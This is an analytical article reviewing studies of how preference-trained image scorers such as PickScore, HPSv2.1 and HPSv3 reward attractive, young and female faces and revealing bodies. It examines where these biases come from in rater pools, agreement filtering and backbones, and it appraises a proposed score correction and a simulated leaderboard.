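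Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so they may have given higher ratings to faces they had already placed first, a weakness that Mannering and colleagues acknowledge. The other two ratings ease this concern a little. Higher-ranked faces also tended to be rated more trustworthy, though the evidence was weaker, but they were not rated more familiar. If people had simply raised every rating for their favourites, familiarity should have risen too.

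The photographs may also differ in quality. The study used none of the 0.38 per cent of CelebA-HQ pictures labelled as blurry, but a sharp photograph can still have poor lighting or an awkward pose. If the more attractive celebrities also had better photographers, some participants were following the fidelity instruction.

### A simulated leaderboard

Websites such as LMArena rank image generators by showing visitors pictures from two of them and asking for a vote. They turn the votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess. After each match, a generator's rating R changes by

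K × (result − expected result), where expected result = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R)/400))

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Mannering and colleagues started two "teams" of faces at 1500 with K = 64, so the first win added 32 points to the winner's rating. They replayed their participants' choices in random order 10,000 times.

The first comparison was between attractive generated faces (average rating 67.9) and less attractive photographed faces (34.1). In the second, the photographed faces were more attractive, but the gap was smaller (63.5 against 53.7).

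| Instruction | Lead of the attractive generated faces over photographs | Lead of the attractive photographs over generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 117 | −3 |
| Aesthetic preference | 131 | 24 |
| Both | 124 | 12 |

A lead of 124 points corresponds to winning about 67 per cent of votes, and a lead of 12 points to about 52 per cent. The standard errors of 0.6 points reflect only the random order of the matches. Every run reuses the same choices by the same 47 people, so the uncertainty about what other people would choose is much larger.

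Mannering and colleagues conclude that the winner depends largely on attractiveness, more than on whether the face is real, and the two match-ups are consistent with that. If the lead grows linearly with the attractiveness gap, generated faces would be about 19 points ahead at equal attractiveness, or 53 per cent of votes. Two match-ups are too few to establish that the relationship is linear, but ratings generally rose with attractiveness when the researchers repeated the simulation at other gaps.

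The simulation is less convincing as evidence that attractiveness beats fidelity, because that reading assumes the photographs are better pictures, and the participants don't seem to have thought so. When judging by fidelity, they ranked generated faces about level with photographs of more attractive people. The researchers support their assumption with an automatic detector, which rated the generated faces as more likely to be fake in 87 of the 100 sets, but this doesn't show that people can tell the two kinds apart. If people saw no difference in quality, attractiveness only had to decide between pictures they considered equally good.

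The effect on a real leaderboard could be much smaller, since visitors also ask for landscapes, logos and dogs. Mannering and colleagues say the simulation shows a vulnerability and do not claim that it measures the distortion. They also checked the 18 models on LMArena's open-weight leaderboard in August 2026. Ten had gone through some form of preference training, three had not, and they could not tell from the documentation for the other five.

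### Forty attributes edited one at a time

To test whether scorers learn the same tendency, Mannering and colleagues used the 16,000 edited faces described earlier, made by altering 100 celebrity photographs along CelebA-HQ's 40 attributes. They gave the prompt "a photo of a face" to every scorer that takes one. The table lists the five attributes whose edit strength correlated most strongly with each score. A minus sign means the score fell as the attribute became more pronounced.

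| Rank | PickScore | MPS | HPSv2.1 | HPSv3 | ImageReward | CLIP | LAION predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Attractive 0.64 | Attractive 0.49 | Attractive 0.68 | Attractive 0.52 | Narrow eyes −0.39 | Heavy make-up −0.33 | Blond hair 0.37 |
| 2nd | Young 0.56 | Pointy nose 0.49 | Chubby −0.58 | Oval face 0.47 | Necklace −0.34 | Bushy eyebrows 0.33 | Pointy nose 0.35 |
| 3rd | Oval face 0.55 | Chubby −0.46 | Oval face 0.49 | Chubby −0.45 | Bushy eyebrows 0.32 | Lipstick −0.31 | Earrings 0.34 |
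| 4th | Arched eyebrows 0.52 | Double chin −0.35 | Bushy eyebrows 0.48 | Bushy eyebrows 0.38 | Attractive 0.30 | Male 0.28 | Arched eyebrows 0.32 |
| 5th | Lipstick 0.51 | Arched eyebrows 0.32 | Rosy cheeks 0.41 | Young 0.37 | Mouth slightly open −0.27 | Necklace −0.27 | Moustache −0.31 |

"Attractive" ranks first for PickScore, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3, ties for first with "pointy nose" for MPS, and ranks fourth for ImageReward. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in scores associated with the edit. For HPSv2.1 that share is 46 per cent, which is large because the rest of the variation includes every difference between the 100 people.

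The ranking of the attributes is less certain than the size of the effect. Each correlation is based on 400 pictures, so its sampling error is roughly 0.04. The correlations for "attractive" and "oval face" in HPSv3 are therefore too close to rank, as are those for the two tied attributes in MPS. Edit strengths also aren't comparable across attributes. A strength of 0.5 might transform a whole face for "attractive" but barely lengthen a nose for "pointy nose", and an attribute that changes the picture more is more likely to rank first.

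"Attractive" is probably not a single property either. CelebA-HQ's label is a yes-or-no judgement by annotators, so the editor learned a mixture of the features those annotators liked. PickScore's next four attributes are youth, an oval face, arched eyebrows and lipstick, which could all be part of that mixture. Raising "attractive" may therefore make a face younger and more feminine, and the table can't separate a preference for beauty from a preference for young women. A clean test would edit attractiveness while holding apparent age and gender fixed, although some people would say the result no longer measures what the annotators meant by "attractive".

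Mannering and colleagues included CLIP and the LAION predictor as controls because neither learned from people's choices between generated pictures. The LAION predictor's list includes earrings, arched eyebrows, blond hair and the absence of a moustache, which are all more common among the women in celebrity photographs. Mannering and colleagues see no pattern in the list, but it fits Taylor and colleagues' finding that captions about women were over-represented among the predictor's high-scoring images. CLIP gives lower scores for make-up and lipstick. PickScore started from a version of CLIP but gives higher scores for lipstick, so preference training probably caused the change.

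### Captions and real photographs

The neutral prompt may leave a scorer with little to judge except looks. Mannering and colleagues therefore repeated the test for "attractive" with three other captions: an empty one, one that named the edited attribute, and one that a language model wrote for each picture.

The correlation held under every kind of caption for PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3. Captions written for the individual picture tended to weaken it, probably because the less attractive version gets some credit for matching a caption that mentions tired eyes or a heavy jaw. For ImageReward, these captions eliminated the correlation.

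ImageReward's raters followed instructions that stressed fidelity, and they described and scored each picture before ranking. Mannering and colleagues suggest that this made the raters slower and more attentive to quality. In their own study, people who took longer showed less of the bias, but not significantly less. The explanation is plausible but hard to confirm by comparing scorers, because ImageReward also differs in its backbone and training images.

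To test unedited photographs, the researchers focused on HPSv3 because it is the only preference-trained scorer in the study that was trained partly on real pictures. Its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness both in CelebA-HQ, which labels attractiveness as yes or no, and in SCUT-FBP5500, a face dataset with beauty ratings from 1 to 5. This is a moderate effect, equal to about 12 per cent of the variation in scores.

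They then used a LASSO regression to find which CelebA-HQ attribute best predicts HPSv3's score. LASSO penalizes every attribute it uses, so weak predictors drop out as the penalty λ rises. "Attractive" stayed in the model until λ reached 0.63, while "wearing hat" and "oval face" dropped out at 0.25. The last attribute to drop out is always the one that correlates most strongly with the score on its own, so the top rank of "attractive" adds little to the correlation of 0.35. Its lead over the next attributes is more informative. "Young" was not among the top five, which suggests that youth predicts little of the score beyond what the "attractive" label already covers.

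Real photographs differ in lighting, focus and retouching, so picture quality remains a possible explanation, although Mannering and colleagues say that using real photographs rules it out.

### Asking for an unattractive face

When Mannering and colleagues tuned image generators using preference scores, the generated faces became more attractive. They used HPSv2.1 to tune Stable Diffusion v1.5 and PickScore to tune a generator trained only on celebrity faces. In both cases, attractiveness rose over three rounds of tuning, according to a separate model they trained on photographs that people had labeled for attractiveness. The faces also became younger and more often female, and tuning with PickScore commonly turned non-White faces into White ones.

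The noise-optimization test with the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" raised the HPSv2.1 score of 5,000 pictures from each of three generators over 20 steps. The estimated attractiveness of PixArt-α's faces rose from 0.15 to 0.87, while their HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348. SDXL-Turbo's faces were never very unattractive, starting at 0.49 and rising to 0.69, while their HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.282 to 0.309.

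At least two explanations fit. HPSv2.1 may give looks so much weight that they override the prompt, or its text network may hardly distinguish "unattractive" from "attractive". Scoring one attractive face against both prompts would help show which is right, because a scorer that distinguishes the two words should give the face a clearly lower score for "unattractive". In a smaller run of 100 pictures for each of three prompts, estimated attractiveness rose whether the prompt asked for an attractive face, an unattractive one or just a face, which is consistent with both explanations. Under either explanation, a user who asks for an unattractive face with this kind of optimization turned on will not get one.

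The optimization test has no neutral baseline, so some of the change may be drift towards the generator's typical face, a concern that also applies to the race tests. PixArt-α's typical face may be an attractive one. The change is probably too large for drift to explain fully, but a run with an objective unrelated to people would have measured the drift.

The results also depend on the model used to measure attractiveness, which agrees with CelebA's yes-or-no labels 81 per cent of the time and was trained on photographs, not generated faces. If CelebA's annotators tended to call young women attractive, a rise in measured attractiveness partly reflects a shift towards young women and is not a fully separate finding.

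In the smaller run, a classifier recorded 61 faces changing from male to female and 3 from female to male, and most faces that changed age became younger. Doh and colleagues' 2025 paper found that gender classifiers make more mistakes on less attractive faces, especially those of non-White women. The optimization made faces more attractive, so a few of the 61 may be women whom the classifier first mistook for men. The classifier labeled every face in this run as White, so the higher error rate for non-White women probably doesn't apply.

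The shift towards women also fits Cai and colleagues' results, in which tuning a video generator on HPSv2.1 lowered the share of men.

### Subtracting attractiveness from the score

Mannering and colleagues also tried to put into practice their proposal that attractiveness should count only when the prompt requests it. Their correction leaves the scorer alone and adjusts its output:

Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁

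Here S is the original score, A is the face's estimated attractiveness and Ŝ is the corrected score. They choose β₀ and β₁ to minimise

loss = ‖S − Ŝ‖² + λ · I(A; Ŝ)

The first term keeps the corrected scores close to the originals. The second contains the mutual information between attractiveness and the corrected score, which is the average of the pointwise mutual information that Taylor and colleagues used for captions. It is zero when a face's attractiveness gives no information about its corrected score. The constant λ, set to eight times the variance of the scores, controls the weight of the second term.

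In an invented example with β₀ = −2 and β₁ = 1.2, a face with an attractiveness of 0.9 and a score of 10.0 gets an adjusted score of 10.0 − 1.8 + 1.2 = 9.4. A face with an attractiveness of 0.3 and a score of 9.6 gets 9.6 − 0.6 + 1.2 = 10.2, so the less attractive face now ranks higher.

They generated 10,000 faces with each of five generators, from prompts that describe faces without mentioning attractiveness. For each generator and scorer, they fitted the correction on 1,000 faces and tested it on the other 9,000. The table gives the correlation between estimated attractiveness and score before and after the correction.

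| Scorer | FLUX.2 Klein | LongCat-Image | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.19 → 0.03 | 0.24 → 0.03 | 0.13 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.08 | 0.25 → 0.11 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.10 → −0.01 | 0.26 → 0.06 | 0.24 → 0.08 | 0.29 → 0.07 | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| HPSv3 | 0.09 → −0.01 | 0.25 → 0.11 | 0.35 → 0.09 | 0.33 → 0.09 | 0.17 → 0.04 |
| MPS | 0.07 → 0.00 | 0.21 → 0.07 | 0.17 → 0.07 | 0.17 → 0.02 | 0.31 → 0.00 |

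The "before" figures run from 0.07 to 0.35, well below the 0.49 to 0.68 for deliberately edited faces. Attractiveness therefore accounts for at most about an eighth of the variation in scores for ordinary generated portraits, and under 1 per cent of the variation in HPSv3's scores for FLUX.2's faces.

The correction lowers the correlations, as expected, because subtracting a multiple of A directly removes a linear dependence on A. Mannering and colleagues describe the changes to the scores as minimal, but for HPSv3 on Stable Diffusion 3.5, lowering the correlation from 0.33 to 0.09 requires a typical change of about a quarter of the scores' standard deviation, which is enough to reverse many close comparisons. They don't test whether people agree with the reversals. If well-drawn faces also look more attractive, the correction removes some credit for good drawing along with the credit for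 beauty.

As fitted, the correction would not fix a leaderboard's bias toward better-looking faces. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the mutual information, so only the first term of the loss determines β₁, and that term is smallest when the average score stays the same. Each generator has its own fit, so one that draws better-looking faces keeps its higher average. Fitting a single β₀ and β₁ to all the generators together would reduce that advantage.

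The correction also depends on the model that estimates attractiveness, and the same model is used to test whether the correction worked. Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that the correction inherits that model's biases. They put more weight on changing how researchers collect preferences, for example by asking about fidelity, limiting the time per picture, or having raters score several qualities separately.

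### From faces to bodies

Abdel Magid and colleagues used noise optimization to test whether raising a score also makes pictures more sexual. Their prompts follow the pattern "full body photo of a Black female riding a bike". They combined two genders, six racial groups and 35 everyday situations, such as eating a banana or standing next to a fire hydrant, and added versions without the race, the situation or both, for a total of 504 prompts. None of the prompts mentions clothing or looks. They used the same three fast generators and 100 optimization steps as in their race test.

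They compared each picture before and after optimization on two measures. The first is a classifier for content that is "not safe for work" (NSFW), which sorts pictures into neutral, low, medium and high. Anything other than neutral counts as 1 and neutral counts as 0. The second is skin exposure:

skin exposure = body skin / (body skin + face + clothing + hair)

where each term is an area in pixels. If a person takes up 1,000 pixels, with 150 of body skin, 50 of face, 700 of clothing and 100 of hair, the ratio is 0.15. If optimization replaces 150 pixels of clothing with skin, it becomes 0.30. The face doesn't count as exposed skin, so a close-up portrait can't score highly by itself.

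Optimizing for PickScore raised the NSFW rate, the share of pictures classified as anything other than neutral, by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Skin exposure rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. The largest increase in the NSFW rate for any combination of scorer and generator was 25 points, with PickScore and a fast version of PixArt-α. The examples include undressing, sexualized poses and nudity.

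The NSFW rate includes mild cases, because a picture in the "low" class counts as much as one in the "high" class. The classifier may also flag women more readily than men for the same clothes, a risk that Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge. Skin exposure doesn't rely on a judgement of what is sexual, and it shows a similar difference between women and men, so classifier bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap. However, skin exposure doesn't distinguish a swimmer from someone in a sexualized pose.

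The neutral baseline is an objective called Incompression, which measures only fine detail and uses no training data. Like JPEG compression, it divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and breaks each block into 64 patterns, from smooth to rapidly varying. It then estimates what share of the 43 most rapidly varying patterns are noticeably strong.

The paper's main text says the baseline maximizes fine detail, but the formula in the supplement is 1 minus the share of fine detail, which rewards smooth pictures. The difference could matter for skin exposure, because smoothing a picture might turn patterned clothing into plain surfaces that look more like skin. PickScore raised both measures more than any of the other five objectives, including the baseline, so general drift from optimization is not enough to explain its result.

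Comparing PickScore with the other scorers is less reliable because each scorer had its own weight in the optimization, as in the race test (PickScore's was 0.05). This doesn't affect the gap between women and men under PickScore, since the weight was the same for both. On SD-Turbo, one of the three generators, ImageReward and the LAION predictor showed similar gaps between women and men in the NSFW rate.

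A preference for attractive faces and a tendency to sexualize bodies seem to be separate biases. HPSv2.1 had the strongest correlation with attractiveness in Mannering and colleagues' edits, but PickScore produced the largest rise in sexual content. A direct test would score fixed pictures of the same person in the same pose wearing a winter coat, a T-shirt and a swimsuit, using a prompt that doesn't mention clothes. Until someone runs it, the size of the preference for revealing clothes on ordinary pictures is unknown.

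Two other papers give some support. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), people rated pictures from two generators. They rated women generated from neutral prompts as less sexual than women generated from prompts with negative words about beauty, and less sexual than men generated from prompts with positive or negative ones. If the generators in Abdel Magid and colleagues' test behave similarly, women in pictures from neutral prompts start out relatively unsexualized, and the optimization adds the sexual content.

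An appendix to *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that generators fine-tuned on PickScore produced more NSFW images than those tuned on HPSv2, even for prompts that were not NSFW. Fine-tuning changes the generator rather than its starting noise, so this shows the same contrast by a different method. The paper attributes the difference to the many sexual prompts in Pick-a-Pic, PickScore's training data.

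## Where the biases come from

A preference-trained scorer can pick up a bias from four sources. The raters may have the bias themselves, or quality may be correlated with some other feature in the images they compared. The rule for keeping or discarding their answers may favor some preferences over others, and the pretrained backbone may already be biased before preference training. For example, Pick-a-Pic's sexual prompts may be a source of bias in one scorer.

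| Source | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Raters | Different people judge the same pictures under the same instructions, and the scorers trained on their votes differ accordingly |
| Pictures | The bias weakens when the same raters judge a wider range of pictures |
| Filtering | The bias grows as the required level of agreement rises |
| Backbone | The backbone shows the bias before preference training, and scorers built on it share the bias whatever their data |

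The published datasets differ in raters, pictures and filtering all at once, so most of the evidence is indirect.

### Who rated the pictures

| Dataset | Raters | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | 4,375 volunteers in the training set | Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion XL variants and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 |
| ImageReward | Contract workers | Stable Diffusion outputs from the DiffusionDB collection |
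| HPDv2 | 57 contractors: 32 women and 25 men, 50 of them aged 35 or under | Nine generators (four in the training set) and 28,272 photographs |
| HPDv3 | 56 per cent women, 89 per cent aged 18 to 40 | 16 generators, Midjourney images and 57,759 photographs |

Ma and colleagues report that 88.95 per cent of HPSv3's raters were between 18 and 40, a figure Guo and colleagues also cite. Ma and colleagues present the raters' youth as an advantage because such raters know current fashion trends. HPDv2's raters were about as young. Neither breakdown includes nationality or ethnicity, which would matter most for the findings on race and culture.

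Kirstain and colleagues recruited Pick-a-Pic's users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. Wu and colleagues point out that the users' anonymity makes possible bias hard to analyse. But Pick-a-Pic has far more raters than HPDv2, which used 50 labelers and seven other contractors to check their work. The labelers produced 107,515 training rankings, or about 2,150 each, so one labeler's habits can visibly affect HPSv2.

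The make-up of a rater pool does not reliably predict the direction of a bias. Most of HPDv2's raters were women, yet their votes leaned towards pictures of men in 18 of 26 activities, and HPSv2.0 also favours men.

Both HPD teams also screened their raters. Wu and colleagues hired 61 per cent of applicants after a ranking test, including some who disagreed with the checkers but explained their choices well. Ma and colleagues used a stricter test. Twenty professional artists judged 600 pairs, and applicants had to match them on at least 16 of 20 randomly chosen pairs. Someone who agrees with the artists 70 per cent of the time would pass about one time in four, and someone who agrees 90 per cent of the time would nearly always pass. The artists' own convergence was 80 per cent. If that means a typical artist sided with the majority on 80 per cent of pairs, that artist would fail the test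 more than a third of the time.

Raters also worked fast in two examples from HPDv3, averaging 9.6 and 5.7 seconds per pair, with the quickest taking about a second. That leaves little time to check a picture against a long prompt, though two examples are weak evidence.

None of this shows that different raters would have produced a different scorer. In the closest experiment, Mannering and colleagues changed the instructions but kept the pictures, which tested the effect of wording rather than of who the raters were.

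### The people behind the LAION predictor

The LAION predictor has the best-documented history. Taylor and colleagues reconstructed how it was made through trace ethnography, which studies the records people leave behind as they work. They used LAION's announcement, the code and data repositories, the academic paper on AVA and an unlisted ten-minute video.

According to the video, LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built the predictor alone. He chose the simple linear model because it "worked best just from visual inspection", and he relied on his own taste when he decided to include each of three datasets once.

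| Dataset | Images | Raters | Median ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 | Members of dpchallenge.com, an English-language photography contest site | 201 |
| Simulacra | 146,372 | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 18 volunteers | 1 |

Each image counts once, so one volunteer's rating of a generated picture can weigh as much as the average of 201 votes on a photograph. About 40 per cent of the images come from the two datasets in which a typical image has one rating. In Simulacra, the 50 most active people supplied 87.4 per cent of the ratings.

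Taylor and colleagues are probably right that the ratings came mainly from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts, but nobody surveyed the raters. The evidence is the contest site's language, the small share of the world that was online at the time, and a warning in Simulacra's documentation that its users were largely Western and liked fantasy and "nerdy" subjects. Their further claim that the predictor reflects one man's taste goes too far, because although Schuhmann chose the model and the mix of training images, contest members rated 60 per cent of those images.

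The way he combined the ratings may matter as much as who gave them. Contest members judged how good a photograph was for a theme, such as skyscapes, so their scores are not comparable between themes. Murray and colleagues, who collected AVA, found that photographs entered under negative themes such as fear tended to get lower scores. The predictor is trained on all the scores as if they were on one scale, so it could learn to mark down frightening pictures even if they were good entries for their theme.

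### Pictures the raters never compared

A pairwise loss trains a scorer only on the differences between pictures that raters compared. Its scores for other kinds of picture depend on how the backbone generalises. The comparisons in Pick-a-Pic and ImageReward include only generated pictures, so scorers trained on them have no preference data for photographs.

PickScore was trained without photographs, and this unfamiliarity could partly explain why it gave heavily blurred photographs higher scores in Xu's audit, while the LAION predictor, trained mostly on photographs, penalised the blur strongly. It can't be the whole explanation, because ImageReward was also trained without photographs and penalised blur.

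Mannering and colleagues treat HPSv3 as the only preference-trained scorer in their study that learned partly from real photographs. Earlier data in the HPS series also included photographs, since HPDv2 contains some from COCO. However, the study tested HPSv2.1, whose training data Cai and colleagues describe as unreleased.

HPDv3's photographs are a narrow selection. Ma and colleagues collected about five million images from the internet and kept about 1 per cent. For the aesthetic filter, they trained a new model on 20,000 newly rated images after finding that LAION's predictor strongly favoured oil paintings, which fits its high scores for Cortès's and Blanchard's street scenes. HPSv3 therefore learned from photographs that another model had already rated as attractive. Grainy or faded ones were probably rare among them, which may partly explain why HPSv3 scored photographs that looked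 like degraded film about 13 points below clean generated pictures.

The generators' settings can also make quality correlate with another trait. Pick-a-Pic varied the guidance scale, which controls how strongly a generator follows the prompt, and users usually preferred pictures made at a scale of 9 to those made at 3. High guidance also tends to strengthen colour and contrast, so a scorer could learn to reward vivid colours from votes cast for other reasons. Scorers trained on Pick-a-Pic probably learned little or none of this bias, because GPT-4 rated the dataset's winning pictures no more colourful than the losing ones.

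Kirstain and colleagues tried to keep sexual content out of Pick-a-Pic by blocking a list of phrases, banning users who generated sexual images and removing matching prompts from the data, but they acknowledge that some sexual images and prompts remain. If both pictures for a sexual prompt are equally revealing, the vote gives the scorer no information about nudity. The remaining content would teach a scorer to prefer nudity only through pairs in which one picture is more revealing and tends to win. No one seems to have counted such pairs.

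HPDv2 gives a rough comparison because Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite its user-written prompts, which sharply reduced the most explicit ones. Some generators produced more sexual images after tuning on PickScore than on HPSv2, as one would expect if prompts mattered, but the scorers' training datasets also have different raters and pictures.

### What an agreement filter removes

Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer a polished picture and 30 per cent prefer a rough one. The label for the pair can come from one person, a majority of nine people, or nine people with the pair discarded unless at least eight agree. The last column gives the score gap that best fits many such labels under the standard preference formula.

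| Rule for the label | Labels for the rough picture (%) | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| One person's choice | 30 | 0.85 |
| Majority of nine | 10 | 2.2 |
| At least eight of nine agree | 0.2 | 6.1 |

The filter discards about 80 per cent of these pairs, but only about 7 per cent of pairs on which 95 per cent of people agree. Contested pairs therefore become scarce, and those that remain look almost unanimous. A scorer trained on them would overstate how much people prefer polish, even if every rater answered honestly.

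For HPDv3, Ma and colleagues collected 9 to 19 judgements per image pair and trained on pairs with a confidence of at least 0.95. They don't give a formula for confidence, and their examples are hard to reconcile. A pair with 88.9 per cent agreement among nine raters has a confidence of 0.98, while one with 94.7 per cent agreement among 19 has only 0.95.

Guo and colleagues argue that the filter discards exactly the disagreement in which unconventional taste would show. They overstate its reach, however, when they say that only pairs above the threshold went into training. HPSv3's training data break down as follows:

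| Pairs | Number | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| New HPDv3 comparisons | 652,000 | Confidence of at least 0.95 |
| HPDv2 | 250,000 | Random sample of pairs chosen by a filtering model |
| Pick-a-Pic | 350,000 | Random sample |
| ImageReward | 120,000 | Random sample |
| Midjourney | 150,000 | Users' own choices |

The agreement filter covers about 43 per cent of the pairs. The filtering model for HPDv2 may have a similar effect. Ma and colleagues trained it on a hand-picked "golden" set, so it probably favours pairs whose labels match that set. The other 41 per cent still contain individual choices, including unusual ones.

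AVA suggests that some disagreement between raters is not noise. It kept the full spread of votes for each photograph, and the photographs with the most disagreement tended to be unconventional, for example in their use of photographic technique. If disagreement comes only from careless raters or pictures of equal quality, removing it would improve the scorer. The LAION predictor loses information about disagreement in a different way, by training on averages. A photograph that half the voters rate 9 and half rate 1 has the same average as one that everybody rates 5.

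The results on deliberately ugly pictures fit Guo and colleagues' argument only loosely. HPSv3 did far worse than PickScore, whose data include ties and were not filtered for annotator agreement. But HPSv2.1 also did much worse than PickScore, and HPDv2, the dataset for its predecessor, had only one annotator for each training ranking. Training HPSv3 with and without the filter would show how much of its behaviour the filter explains.

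### Before and after preference training

The backbone is the easiest source of bias to test, because one can score the same pictures with the model before and after preference training. The table lists comparisons of this kind from earlier sections. The last row shows CLIP's and HPSv2's scores multiplied by 100, which puts them roughly on PickScore's scale.

| Test | Backbone | After preference training | Change |
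|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of score with edits for attractiveness | CLIP: at most 0.27 in size | PickScore 0.64, HPSv2.1 0.68 | Added |
| Correlation of score with edits for lipstick | CLIP −0.31 | PickScore +0.51 | Reversed |
| Gap in favour of men in activity scenes | CLIP −0.07 | HPSv2.0 +0.60, HPSv2.1 −0.10, PickScore −0.12 | Added in HPSv2.0 only |
| Prefers a picture that ignores an unconventional prompt (%) | CLIP-L 8.7, BLIP-L 3.5 | PickScore 14.9, HPSv2.1 43.5, ImageReward 23.8 | Increased |
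| Rejects a caption with swapped words (%) | CLIP 71.9 | PickScore 64.9, HPSv2 67.0 | Weakness kept, slightly worse |
| Rejects a caption with the wrong position (WhatsUp, %) | CLIP 48.9 | PickScore 50.6, HPSv2 50.0 | Weakness kept |
| Points lost when the generator elaborates on the prompt | CLIP 1.4 | PickScore 0.02, HPSv2 0.1 | Reduced |

Preference training mostly adds biases about how pictures and people look, and does little to fix the backbone's weaknesses with language. This fits Su and colleagues' explanation that a scorer trained on votes between two pictures for the same prompt learns mainly about the pictures.

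Kirstain and colleagues noticed the same trade-off when they compared PickScore with CLIP-H, the model it started from. PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5 per cent accuracy, up from 60.8 for CLIP-H, and it often chose the better-looking picture, sometimes over one that matched the prompt more faithfully.

The gender row gives the strongest evidence that a bias came from the data. Cai and colleagues describe CLIP as the shared base of HPSv2.0, HPSv2.1 and PickScore, but only HPSv2.0 moved strongly towards men. A bias that came from CLIP should have appeared in all three. HPDv2 differs from the other datasets in both its raters and its pictures, so the row can't show which of the two was responsible. The race comparison is less helpful. CLIP slightly favoured White people in Cai and colleagues' scenes, and White people's relative score fell in all three scorers, although Cai and colleagues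 report that the raters behind HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic preferred White people. Either the raters had no such preference or the scorers did not learn it.

Some comparisons in the table are less direct than they appear. CLIP-L is smaller than the ViT-H version that PickScore and HPSv2 are built on, so backbone size may explain part of the difference on unconventional prompts. There is no "after" figure for the response to printed text, which CLIP learned from captions that repeat the words in a picture.

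Ma and colleagues ran the reverse experiment, keeping HPSv3's backbone and changing the data. The figures are percentages of people's choices predicted correctly.

| Training data | ImageReward test | Pick-a-Pic test | HPDv2 test | HPDv3 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.5 | 64.4 | 80.5 | 63.4 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 61.0 | 70.6 | 80.2 | 64.9 |
| HPDv2 | 62.6 | 64.4 | 82.3 | 66.6 |
| HPSv3's full mixture | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |

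Trained only on Pick-a-Pic, the large vision-language model got 70.6 per cent on Pick-a-Pic's test set, while PickScore, with its much older backbone, got 70.5. On HPDv2, the large model was a point behind HPSv2. Accuracy on these datasets depended almost entirely on the votes and pictures. The backbone mattered much more on HPDv3's newer pictures, where a CLIP model trained the same way as HPSv3 got only 63.5 per cent. These results measure accuracy rather than bias, and nobody seems to have tested the single-dataset versions on edited faces or unconventional prompts. If attractiveness affected the scores of the Pick-a-Pic and HPDv2 versions much more than those of the ImageReward version, the backbone could not explain the difference.
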